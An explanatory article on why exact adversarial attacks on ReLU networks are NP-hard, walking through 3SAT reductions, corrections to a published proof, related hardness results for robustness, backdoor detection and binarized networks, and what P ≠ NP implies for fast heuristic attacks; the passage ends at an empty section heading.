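# Why efficient attacks on neural networks cannot be exact unless P equals NP, and what approximate attacks can guarantee

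## What counts as an exact attack, and what do P and NP mean here?

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine learning model give a different answer. In the standard example, the attack alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier puts the altered photograph in another class. Researchers run attacks mostly to find out how fragile a model is. A failed attack shows that no harmful change exists only if the attack always finds one when there is one to find; otherwise, it may have missed one. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that this search is NP-hard for a common type of neural network. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast algorithm can find a harmful change in every case where one exists.

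### Classifiers, norms and the perturbation budget

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the brightness values of an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the highest-scoring label. With two labels, a single score is enough, and the classifier returns "plus" if the score is zero or more and "minus" if it is negative.

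A ReLU network is a neural network that computes its scores using only sums, multiplication by constants, and the function max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The constants are the network's weights, and training sets their values. The network can combine these operations to compute many other functions, such as the absolute value of x, which equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

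The size of a change is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest shift in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the shifts. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets an attack change every pixel a little, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm lets it change a few pixels a lot, provided the total stays low.

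The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attack may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. An adversarial example for x is an input within distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently from x. An input is attackable if it has an adversarial example, whether or not anyone has found one. Marro and Lombardi also allow for targeted attacks, which must make the classifier assign one chosen label, while an untargeted attack may produce any label other than the one assigned to x.

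This definition compares against the classifier's own answer at x, not the true label. So if a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, a small change that makes it answer "cat" counts as an adversarial example. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) discusses this oddity and the alternative of comparing with the true label. Its guarantees for finding adversarial examples hold under either definition.

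### Three forms of the attack problem

The simplest form is the yes-or-no question of whether x has an adversarial example within a budget ε. In the second form, there is no budget, and the task is to find the nearest input with a different label. The distance from x to that input is called the decision boundary distance. In the third form, the task is to find the largest value that some attack objective can reach within the budget. A natural objective is the margin, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the current label. Ignoring ties, the margin is positive exactly when the label has changed.

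For a linear classifier, all three are easy. For example, the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 equals 1 at the point (1, 0.5), so the label is "plus" and the attack has to push the score below zero. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate may move by up to ε, independently of the other. Lowering x₁ by ε reduces the score by 2ε, and raising x₂ by ε reduces it by another ε. No other allowed move reduces the score more, so the lowest reachable score is 1 − 3ε.

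With ε = 0.3 the lowest score is 0.1, which proves that no adversarial example exists. With ε = 0.4 the lowest score is −0.2, at the point (0.6, 0.9), which is an adversarial example. The lowest score reaches zero at ε = 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, at the point (0.667, 0.833), so the boundary distance is 1/3. A score of exactly zero counts as "plus", a convention Awasthi and colleagues also adopt, so the boundary point keeps its old label and the adversarial examples begin just beyond it.

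The general rule is to move each coordinate by ε according to the sign of its weight: against the sign if the score at x is positive, with the sign if it is negative. The ℓ∞ boundary distance is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Awasthi and colleagues prove that this procedure finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, in time proportional to the number of coordinates. The other norms have equally simple rules, though the nearest point on the boundary changes:

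| Norm | Size of a change | Boundary point nearest to (1, 0.5) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single shift | (0.667, 0.833) | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line length | (0.6, 0.7) | 1/√5 ≈ 0.447 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the shifts | (0.5, 0.5) | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The rule works because each coordinate contributes to the score separately, but even a single layer of ReLU operations can make the contributions depend on each other. Consider the score 1 − |x₁ − x₂| at the point (0, 0). Raising both coordinates equally leaves the score unchanged. To lower it as far as possible, the attack has to move them in opposite directions, so the right direction for x₁ depends on the direction of x₂. With two coordinates, the attack can try every combination. If a network subtracts many such terms over n coordinates, the lowest score lies at a corner of the box of permitted inputs, which has 2ⁿ corners.

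Even when none of the three forms is easy, a method for solving any one of them can be used to solve the others. Comparing the boundary distance with ε answers the yes-or-no question. One can find the boundary distance by asking the yes-or-no question with different budgets, halving the range each time. For images with 8 bits per pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance between two images is always a multiple of 1/255, so eight questions are enough. The sign of the largest margin within the budget also answers the yes-or-no question. One can find that margin from yes-or-no answers by subtracting different constants from the rival scores and asking each time whether a rival can still win.

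This last link depends on the choice of objective. Many practical attacks maximise the cross-entropy loss, which training is meant to reduce, as a proxy for changing the label. The loss and the margin rank inputs in the same order when there are two labels, but can rank them differently when there are three. Suppose that at one point within the budget both rival labels' scores trail the current label's by 0.1, and at another point one rival's score leads by 0.1 while the other's trails by 10. The loss is about 1.03 at the first point and about 0.74 at the second, but only the second is an adversarial example. An algorithm that maximised the loss exactly would choose the first point over the second and so miss the adversarial example.

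### Exact attacks, heuristic attacks and one-sided error

Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it always returns a nearest adversarial example or, for the yes-or-no form, if it succeeds if and only if an adversarial example exists. Every other attack is heuristic. The definition sets no limit on running time. Because computers store inputs with limited precision, an exact attack could in principle try every input within the budget, but it would take far too long to be useful. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixel values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ candidates, or roughly 10³⁷⁴.

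A heuristic attack can err only by missing an adversarial example that exists. If it returns a candidate, anyone can check it by measuring its distance to the original, running the network on both inputs, and comparing the labels. This check doesn't depend on how the attack found the candidate. If the attack returns nothing, that failure alone doesn't show whether the input has no adversarial example or the search missed one.

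Some methods instead compute a lower bound on the decision boundary distance. If the bound exceeds ε, it is a certificate, which is a proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget around that input. If the bound falls short of ε, such an example may or may not exist, because the bound may be loose. An attack gives an upper bound on the same distance, so when the two bounds are equal, the distance is known exactly.

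The two halves of this work, finding the best answer and proving that it is the best, can require very different amounts of computation. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example from another field, the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a tour of length 855,597 in March 2003. By June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528, which left a gap of 69 units. They did not prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest possible until May 2004, after a computation equivalent to about 85 years on a single machine.

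### P, NP and 3SAT

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. This means that even on the hardest inputs, the number of steps is at most proportional to the square of the input's length, its cube, or some other fixed power. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short witness that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial", and it includes every problem in P. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

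The textbook example of a problem in NP is 3SAT. An instance is a logical formula over variables that can be true or false. The formula consists of clauses, each clause offers up to three alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. Here is a small one:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the formula, whatever d is, and we can check this by looking at each clause once. The obvious way to find such an assignment is to try all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables, which for 100 variables is more than 10³⁰. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic produced in 2026 reduce the time to 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n/√(log n). This is slightly less than exponential, which refutes a well-known conjecture about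 3SAT, but it still grows faster than any polynomial.

3SAT is important because every problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, because we can translate any instance of A into an instance of B and solve that. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Reducing 3SAT to a new problem is therefore enough to show that the new problem is NP-hard. Translating 3SAT into attacks shows that attacks are at least as hard as 3SAT, whereas the reverse translation would show only that they are no harder.

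The yes-or-no form of the attack problem is in NP because an adversarial example is its own witness. Marro and Lombardi assume inputs of fixed size and precision, as in image files, which keeps the witness short. They prove that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks by a reduction from 3SAT. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has a short witness that is quick to check. Deciding whether the classifier is robust at x, meaning that x has no adversarial example within ε, is in coNP because a single adversarial example proves that the answer is "no". Marro and Lombardi note that this problem is coNP-complete. One-sided error has the same cause, since a successful attack produces an example that anyone can check quickly, but nobody knows a general way to prove robustness that is equally short.

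An instance of the attack problem consists of x, the budget and the network, so running time is measured against their combined length, including all the weights. An attack whose running time grows in proportion to the number of pixels but doubles with every additional ReLU operation is not a polynomial-time attack. NP-hardness applies to algorithms that accept any network as input. A single trained network has a fixed size, so there is no growth to measure.

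P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), wrote that he firmly believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, since a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after new 3SAT algorithms appeared, then raised it by a point when proofs of a related algebraic conjecture came out. Until someone proves P ≠ NP, the claim that no polynomial-time attack on ReLU networks is exact must carry the condition "unless P = NP".

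## Why is it NP-hard to decide whether an adversarial example exists?

The proof has two halves. The first shows that the attack problem is in NP, because every "yes" answer has a short witness. The second turns any 3SAT formula into a ReLU network and a starting input, so that the input has an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Marro and Lombardi prove both halves for untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, then extend the result to other cases. The version below corrects a few slips in their appendix, one of which would break the construction if taken literally.

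### An adversarial example is a short witness

An adversarial example is its own witness if it is short enough to write down. Marro and Lombardi ensure this by assuming fixed size and precision, which means that every input fits into the same number of bits and any two different inputs are at least µ > 0 apart. Most image formats satisfy this assumption, as do arrays of 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, but the set of all rational numbers between 0 and 1 does not.

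Membership in NP does not depend on the assumption. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that short witnesses exist even when inputs can be arbitrary real numbers. On any given input, each ReLU is either active and returns its argument, or inactive and returns zero. Once we fix these states for the whole network, its output is a linear function of the input, and the question becomes whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. A solvable system with rational coefficients always has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the system. The ℓ∞ budget adds only two linear inequalities per coordinate, so the same argument applies.

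The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of ReLU states. Linear programming solves the linear system for each combination in polynomial time, but a network with k ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ combinations. If k stays below a fixed limit, an algorithm can try them all, so the problem is in P however many inputs the network has.

### Logic gates made of ReLUs

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, whereas a truth value has to jump from 0 to 1. The difference of two ReLUs comes close to a jump:

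step₀(x) = (max(x, 0) − max(x − µ, 0)) / µ

This function is 0 up to x = 0, climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = µ, and stays there. If x takes only values that are multiples of µ, it never lands on the slope, and step₀ tells us exactly whether x is greater than 0. Moving the slope to the left of zero gives a second function, which tells us whether x is at least 0:

step₁(x) = (max(x + µ, 0) − max(x, 0)) / µ

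The logic gates follow from these. NOT needs no step at all, because it is just 1 − x. AND has to return 1 only when both of its arguments are 1, and OR when at least one of them is:

| Gate | (0, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: step₁(x + y − 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR in the paper: step₁(x + y) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR corrected: step₁(x + y − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The OR gate in Marro and Lombardi's appendix always returns 1. With that gate, every clause would count as satisfied, and the network would have adversarial examples for every formula, even unsatisfiable ones. Subtracting 1 from the sum inside the step function fixes this. The corrected gates also work for more inputs. The OR of three values is step₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), and the AND of m values is step₁(x₁ + … + xₘ − m).

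The NOT and AND gates in the appendix are correct, but three other formulas need correction. The test for x > k should be step₀(x − k), not step₀(x, k). The function that translates an input into truth values is written as a single OR over all coordinates, but the proof needs a list with one truth value per coordinate. Under the paper's rule for tracking precision, the possible sums of two quantities are spaced no more closely than the values of the finer one. This is false for multiples of 1/2 and multiples of 1/3, whose sums can be 1/6 apart. The theorem still holds despite these errors. The construction below doesn't rely on the faulty precision rule, because every step function in it receives either an input coordinate minus ½ or a whole number.

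### From a formula to a network

Take a 3SAT formula with n variables and m clauses. The corresponding instance of the attack problem looks like this:

1. The starting input is s = (½, …, ½) and the budget is ½ in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack can therefore reach every point whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1.
2. Coordinate i stands for variable i. The network computes tᵢ = step₀(xᵢ − ½), which is 1 ("true") if xᵢ is above ½ and 0 ("false") otherwise.
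3. For each clause, an OR gate combines the three alternatives, using tᵢ for a variable and 1 − tᵢ for its negation. An AND gate then combines the clauses.
4. A guard checks whether x is the starting input, which is the case if every coordinate is at least ½ and none is above it. The network gives x the label 1 if the formula comes out true and x is not the starting input. Otherwise it gives the label 0.

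The guard is there because s itself translates into the assignment that makes every variable false. If that assignment satisfied the formula, s would have the label 1, and an attack would have to look for assignments that violate the formula. With the guard, s always has the label 0, so an adversarial example is any reachable input with the label 1.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, then that assignment, written as a list of zeros and ones, is an adversarial example. It lies within the budget and differs from s, and step 2 translates it back into the same assignment, so the network labels it 1. Conversely, if an adversarial example x′ exists, its label is 1, so the truth values t₁, …, tₙ that the network computed from x′ satisfy the formula. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

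Constructing the network takes polynomial time because it needs only a few ReLUs per variable, two per clause, and a few more for the final gates. A polynomial-time exact attack would therefore let us solve 3SAT in polynomial time by building the network, running the attack, and reporting whether it succeeded.

The ℓ∞ proof needs only three values per coordinate (0, ½ and 1), so the hardness does not depend on high precision. An 8-bit pixel has no exact middle value, but the proof still works if the pixel starts at 127, the budget is 128, and "true" means above 127.

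### A worked example with two variables

Two variables a and b give a square of reachable inputs with the starting point (½, ½) at its centre. The network divides the square into quarters, one for each assignment. Consider the formula with the clauses (a or b), (not a or b), (a or not b) and (not a or not b). Each assignment violates exactly one of them:

| Part of the square | Assignment | Violated clause |
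|---|---|---|
| both coordinates at most ½ | a false, b false | a or b |
| only the first above ½ | a true, b false | not a or b |
| only the second above ½ | a false, b true | a or not b |
| both coordinates above ½ | a true, b true | not a or not b |

Three of the four clauses are always satisfied, so the final AND gate returns step₁(3 − 4) = 0. The network labels every input 0, which means it is robust at (½, ½) and no attack can succeed.

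If we drop the last clause, the assignment "both true" satisfies the remaining clauses, and the adversarial examples are exactly the inputs with both coordinates above ½. With precision µ = 0.1 and input (0.6, 0.7), the two step functions receive 0.1 and 0.2, and both return 1. The clause (a or b) gives step₁(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The clause (not a or b) gives step₁(0 + 1 − 1) = 1, and so does (a or not b). The AND gate returns step₁(3 − 3) = 1, so the label changes. At (0.6, 0.4), the clause (not a or b) gives step₁(0 + 0 − 1) = 0, and the label stays at 0. The uncorrected OR gate would have returned 1 and produced a false adversarial example.

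The guard matters if we instead drop the clause (a or b) from the original four. The only satisfying assignment is then "both false", which is also the assignment the starting point translates into. The guard keeps the label of (½, ½) at 0, but every other input with both coordinates at most ½ is an adversarial example.

Marro and Lombardi use clauses with exactly three alternatives. Repeating an alternative pads a shorter clause to three, so (a or b) becomes (a or b or b), and the gates still work. If a definition of 3SAT requires three different variables in each clause, one can instead add a new variable c and replace (a or b) with the two clauses (a or b or c) and (a or b or not c). Whatever the value of c, one of these clauses is true and the other reduces to (a or b). In the example, the four clauses become eight, and each of the eight assignments to a, b and c violates exactly one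 of them.

### Other norms, targeted attacks and proofs of robustness

Under other norms, the corners of the cube can be more than ½ from the centre. With 100 variables, a corner is at an ℓ2 distance of 5. But the network's output depends only on which side of ½ each coordinate is on, so the adversarial example doesn't have to be a corner. Moving every coordinate by 0.05, up for "true" and down for "false", encodes the same assignment at an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. In general, a shift of ½ · n^(−1/p) per coordinate, or any smaller shift that the precision permits, stays within the ℓp budget. (The paper understates this point's distance from the centre, but the proof only needs the distance to be at most ½.) The converse direction needs no change, because any input with the label 1 yields a satisfying assignment, wherever it lies. The problem is therefore NP-complete for every p >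 0.

Targeted attacks are equally hard because the network has only two labels, so changing the label from 0 to anything else means changing it to 1. The result also holds for any broader class of classifiers that includes ReLU networks and whose members run in polynomial time, because the witness is still quick to check and the networks built above are still valid inputs to the problem.

The same construction shows that deciding whether a network is robust is coNP-hard. The network is robust at s exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is the standard coNP-complete problem. In the two-variable example, we proved robustness by ruling out all four quarters of the square. With n variables there are 2ⁿ such regions, though we can often rule out many of them at once with a clever argument.

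### What the earlier proofs lacked

In *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program, Katz, Barrett and colleagues had already studied a more general question, now known as the reachability problem. Given linear constraints on a network's inputs and on its outputs, does any permitted input lead to a permitted output? They argued that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An attack is a special case in which the permitted inputs form a ball around one point and the permitted outputs are those with a different label. Special cases can be easier than the general problem, so the attack problem needed its own proof. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018), Sinha and colleagues had taken a step towards one by using the reachability result to show that finding the perturbation with the highest loss is NP-hard for ReLU networks.

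The original proof for reachability had gaps in both halves, as Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out, although they saw no reason to doubt the result. For membership in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a suitable input without showing that a short one exists. The argument from linear programming closes this gap. The problem in the other half concerned truth values. Inputs are real numbers, so the reduction has to prevent an input such as 0.5 from passing as a half-true variable. Katz and colleagues attached the following small network to each input x, with a small constant δ:

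z = max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x + δ − 1)

They then required z to lie between 0 and δ, wrongly assuming that this would force x to be close to 0 or 1. With δ = 0.1, x = 0.5 gives z = 0, which meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange replace the formula with |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute, and require the result to be exactly 0. This happens only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues published a different fix in 2021.

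The construction from the previous pages would have the same weakness if we ran it on real numbers. In the example of the unsatisfiable formula with four clauses, we can set both coordinates to ½ + µ/2, which is halfway up the slope of the step function. Both variables and their negations then have the truth value ½. Each OR gate receives ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 and returns 1, so the AND gate also returns 1, and there is an adversarial example even though no assignment satisfies the formula. Marro and Lombardi's proof therefore relies on fixed precision, which guarantees that no input falls on the slope.

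*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a network that avoids the problem without restricting the inputs. If x is the input for the variable *a*, the network gives *a* the value 2(x − ½) and its negation the value 2(½ − x), both cut off below 0 and above 1, so at most one of the two is positive. The value of a clause is the sum of the values of its three alternatives, cut off at 1, and the output M is the sum over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, M is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1. With m clauses, M therefore reaches m if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise never exceeds m − 1.

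This gives another proof that attacks are NP-hard, this time for real inputs. The classifier outputs 1 when M is at least m − ½, and the attack again starts from (½, …, ½) with a budget of ½. M is 0 at the starting point, so no guard is needed. In the example with three clauses, the adversarial examples now fill a small triangle in the upper right corner of the square, where the two coordinates add up to at least 1.75.

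### One hidden layer is enough

One might hope that the hardness comes from stacking gates on top of each other and that shallow networks are easier to attack. Sälzer and Lange show that reachability is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLUs and a single output. Their network computes

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − v_C)

where v_C is the sum of the alternatives in clause C, with xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. All inputs lie between 0 and 1. The first sum rewards inputs for being far from ½, and it reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every coordinate is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty. At a corner of the cube it equals the number of violated clauses. So y can reach n/2 only at a corner that represents a satisfying assignment. The whole network needs 2n + m ReLUs.

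They use this to prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output n/2 is reachable, and the proof extends easily to attacks. Suppose the classifier labels an input "plus" if y is at least n/2 and "minus" otherwise, and the attack starts from (½, …, ½) with a budget of ½. At the starting point, the first sum is 0, and no clause incurs a penalty because three alternatives worth ½ each add up to 1.5. The output is therefore 0 and the label is "minus". An adversarial example exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so attacking a network is NP-hard even if it has only one hidden layer.

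In this form the adversarial examples are isolated corners, but the hardness does not depend on requiring an exact equality. If the alternatives in each clause use different variables and the formula is unsatisfiable, y is at most n/2 − 1 everywhere in the cube. We can therefore lower the threshold to n/2 − ½ without changing any answer. In the two-variable example, the highest value of y is 1 with three clauses and 0 with all four.

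The hardness does not depend on unusual weights either. For any two positive rational numbers c and d, Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability remains NP-hard when all weights and constants in the network are −c, 0 or d, though their proof uses eight layers and several outputs. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and a single output ever has a positive output, even with no constraints on the input.

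### Other security properties

The same kind of reduction works for many other questions about a trained network. Wurm starts from max(0, M − (m − 1)), a function that is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 if it is satisfiable. Deciding whether a network's output is constant is therefore coNP-hard. It follows that three other problems are coNP-complete: deciding whether an output is independent of the secret part of an input, whether a score never falls when a given input rises (already known for ReLU networks), and whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a protected attribute changes.

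Detecting backdoors is harder still. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until an image carries a certain trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, and then always returns the label that the attacker chose. Detecting one means deciding whether some patch makes the network return that label for every image carrying it. Checking even a single patch amounts to proving robustness over all possible images. Wurm shows that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Most complexity theorists expect this class to be strictly larger than NP, and larger even than the class of problems that an ordinary polynomial-time algorithm could solve with the same help. If the latter is true, no method can always detect backdoors with polynomially many robustness checks and a polynomial amount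 of other work. For robust training, deciding whether any permitted choice of weights makes a ReLU network robust at even one given input is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to Marro and Lombardi.

Wurm's proof assumes that the pixels of the patch take values from a finite list. If they could be any real number, an attacker could set one of them to ½, which would make a variable and its negation both count as false. The clause (u or not u or u) is true under every assignment, but the network gives it the value 0 when the pixel for u is ½. Whether detection is equally hard for real-valued triggers remains open.

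The complexity changes again when the weights are uncertain, as with memory faults or imprecise analogue chips. Reachability is easy for a network without ReLUs if its weights are fixed, because the network is then a linear function. But uncertain weights are unknowns that multiply each other from layer to layer, which makes reachability as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Wurm proves this result for networks without ReLUs, even if every weight may deviate only very slightly from its nominal value. The proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional layers.

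### Binarized networks

Binarized neural networks replace the ReLU with the sign function, which returns +1 for inputs of at least 0 and −1 otherwise. They run efficiently on small devices, and they make the reduction from logic particularly simple because every signal is already a truth value. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) use sign(x + y + z + 2) as the OR of three values and sign(x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) as the AND of m values. It follows that deciding whether such a network ever returns +1 is NP-complete.

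Goyal and Dutta then consider attacks that cover a rectangular part of an image. If the attack can choose every covered pixel separately, deciding whether it can change the label is NP-complete. In the reduction, the rectangle covers the whole image, and the first layer turns each pixel into a truth value by comparing it with 127.5. They simply assume that the original image has the label −1. Such an image is easy to construct by taking a clause that doesn't contain both a variable and its negation and choosing pixels that make all its literals false.

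If all covered pixels must have the same colour c, the problem is in P. For a given position of the rectangle, the argument of each first-layer neuron has the form k·c + q with constants k and q, so its sign changes at most once as c increases. A first layer with N neurons therefore has at most N turning points, and the network's output is constant between them. It is enough to run the network at each turning point and at one colour in each interval between and beyond them, for every position of the rectangle. Goyal and Dutta's list of test colours leaves out most of the intervals, but they are necessary because a neuron with a negative k returns +1 at its turning point and −1 just above it. The network is the same kind as before, but the attack now controls a single number instead of setting every covered pixel independently.

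## What does P ≠ NP rule out for polynomial-time attacks, and what does it leave open?

Unless P = NP, no attack on ReLU networks can be exact, fast and fully general at the same time. The argument has four premises:

1. The attack accepts every ReLU network, input and budget, and its running time is at most a polynomial in their combined length.
2. The attack returns an adversarial example whenever one exists.
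3. A polynomial-time procedure turns any 3SAT formula into a network, an input and a budget, such that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.
4. Checking whether a candidate is an adversarial example takes polynomial time.

An attack that satisfied premises 1 and 2 would turn the reduction into a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT, so P would equal NP. For example, if a formula of length L becomes an attack problem of length L² and the attack takes cubic time, the attack needs about L⁶ steps, which is still polynomial. Premises 3 and 4 are theorems, so if P ≠ NP, no attack satisfies both 1 and 2.

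P ≠ NP leaves open attacks that give up speed, generality or guaranteed success. Exact solvers guarantee success but can take exponential time. Some attacks are fast and exact but work only on special classes of classifiers. Most practical attacks are fast and general but sometimes fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

### Every fast attack misses infinitely many cases

If P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many combinations of network, input and budget, every polynomial-time attack fails to find an adversarial example that exists. Suppose a polynomial-time attack failed on only finitely many combinations. A table could list them, each with one of its adversarial examples, and the attack could check the table first. The table has a fixed size, so the attack would still run in polynomial time, and it would never miss. This would make P equal NP even if nobody knew what the table contained,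 because such an algorithm only has to exist. The same result holds within any class of networks for which the problem stays NP-hard, such as networks with one hidden layer.

Researchers often run several attacks on the same input and keep the best result. A fixed pool of polynomial-time attacks is itself a polynomial-time attack, so there are infinitely many attackable triples on which every attack in the pool fails.

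Randomness doesn't help much either. Many attacks start from a random point near the input and try another if they find nothing. If such an attack ran in polynomial time and succeeded with probability at least ½ on every attackable input, 3SAT would be in RP, the class of problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm accepts every "yes" instance with probability at least ½ and never accepts a "no" instance. RP is contained in NP, because the random choices that lead to acceptance are a witness, so NP and RP would be equal.

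Any inverse polynomial could replace the value ½, because the attack can be repeated. Twenty independent runs reduce a miss probability of ½ to less than one in a million. If a single run succeeds with probability at least 1/n² on triples of length n, then n² independent runs all miss with probability at most 37%. So if NP ≠ RP, then for every polynomial p there are infinitely many attackable triples on which a single run succeeds with probability below 1/p(n), and no polynomial number of restarts is enough to make the attack reliable on every attackable triple.

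P ≠ NP might be true while NP = RP, so the result for randomised attacks needs the slightly stronger assumption that NP ≠ RP. Few researchers expect the difference to matter. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) reports that most complexity theorists conjecture that P = BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most ⅓, whether the correct answer is yes or no. RP lies between P and BPP, so under this conjecture NP = RP would imply P = NP.

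### If P = NP, an exact attack exists

Conversely, if P = NP, we can answer the yes-or-no form of the attack problem in polynomial time, then find the nearest adversarial example by answering a few more questions of the same kind.

The halving search described earlier finds the smallest budget for which an adversarial example exists. For 8-bit images under the ℓ∞ norm, it needs only eight questions. Under the ℓ2 norm, the squared distance between two 28 by 28 greyscale images, measured in brightness steps, is a whole number of at most 784 × 255², or about 51 million, so 26 questions are enough.

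We then find the adversarial example one bit at a time. We ask whether any adversarial example within this smallest budget has 0 as its first bit. If so, we set the bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. We then do the same for the next bit, keeping the earlier bits fixed. These questions differ from the original one, but they are also in NP, since the adversarial example is still its own witness.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 3, so each pixel takes two bits. The starting image is (1, 1), and the nearest adversarial examples are (2, 0) and (2, 2), both at an ℓ∞ distance of 1. In bits, these are 10 00 and 10 10. Both start with 1, so the procedure sets the first bit to 1. It can then set each of the other three bits to 0, which gives 10 00, the image (2, 0). For an image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each, the procedure needs 6,272 questions, one for each bit,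 after the search for the budget.

Exact polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks therefore exist if and only if P = NP. Such an attack could still be too slow to use, since a running time of n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial.

### How often must a fast attack fail?

Infinitely many failures could still be rare among all inputs. Hemaspaandra and Williams survey theorems from the 1980s and later that limit how rare such failures can be. The theorems concern the number of inputs of each length n on which a deterministic polynomial-time heuristic for an NP-hard problem gives the wrong answer. If that number never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, then P = NP. An attack that answers "no" when it finds nothing errs only on attackable triples. So if P ≠ NP, the attack misses more than n¹⁰ attackable triples at infinitely many lengths n, and the same holds for any other polynomial.

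Larger numbers of errors also have consequences that complexity theorists consider unlikely. If a heuristic made at most about n^(log n) errors among inputs of each length n, every problem in NP could be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time. Even if the number of errors stayed below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes that starts with P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ, and most complexity theorists expect each class to be strictly larger than the one before.

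These failures are numerous, but they can still be a vanishing share of the 2ⁿ strings of length n. Hemaspaandra and Williams illustrate this with a padding trick. Suppose a file format requires every attack problem of length L to end in L² ones. The problem is still NP-hard, because adding the ones takes polynomial time, but only about 2^√n strings of length n are well-formed. With n = 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰ strings out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and a heuristic that always answers "no" is right about all the others. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) makes the same point with an NP-complete problem on which the heuristic "reject all instances" has an exponentially small error rate. An attack that never returned anything would have an equally low error rate on the padded problem, but it would miss every adversarial example.

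A claim about how often an attack fails must therefore specify the distribution of the triples. Bogdanov and Trevisan's monograph *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic's error probability relative to such a distribution. One of its definitions calls a problem easy on average if a single algorithm can reach any desired error probability δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The monograph also covers errorless algorithms, which either give the correct answer or report failure. An attack combined with a method for computing certificates is such an algorithm, since it returns an adversarial example, a certificate, or neither.

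The relevant distribution for attacks in practice would cover the data, the random initial weights and the training procedure. The reduction from 3SAT gives no information about how an attack performs under such a distribution. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge this and consider average-case proofs very difficult to obtain except in special cases.

### Fixed networks and trained networks

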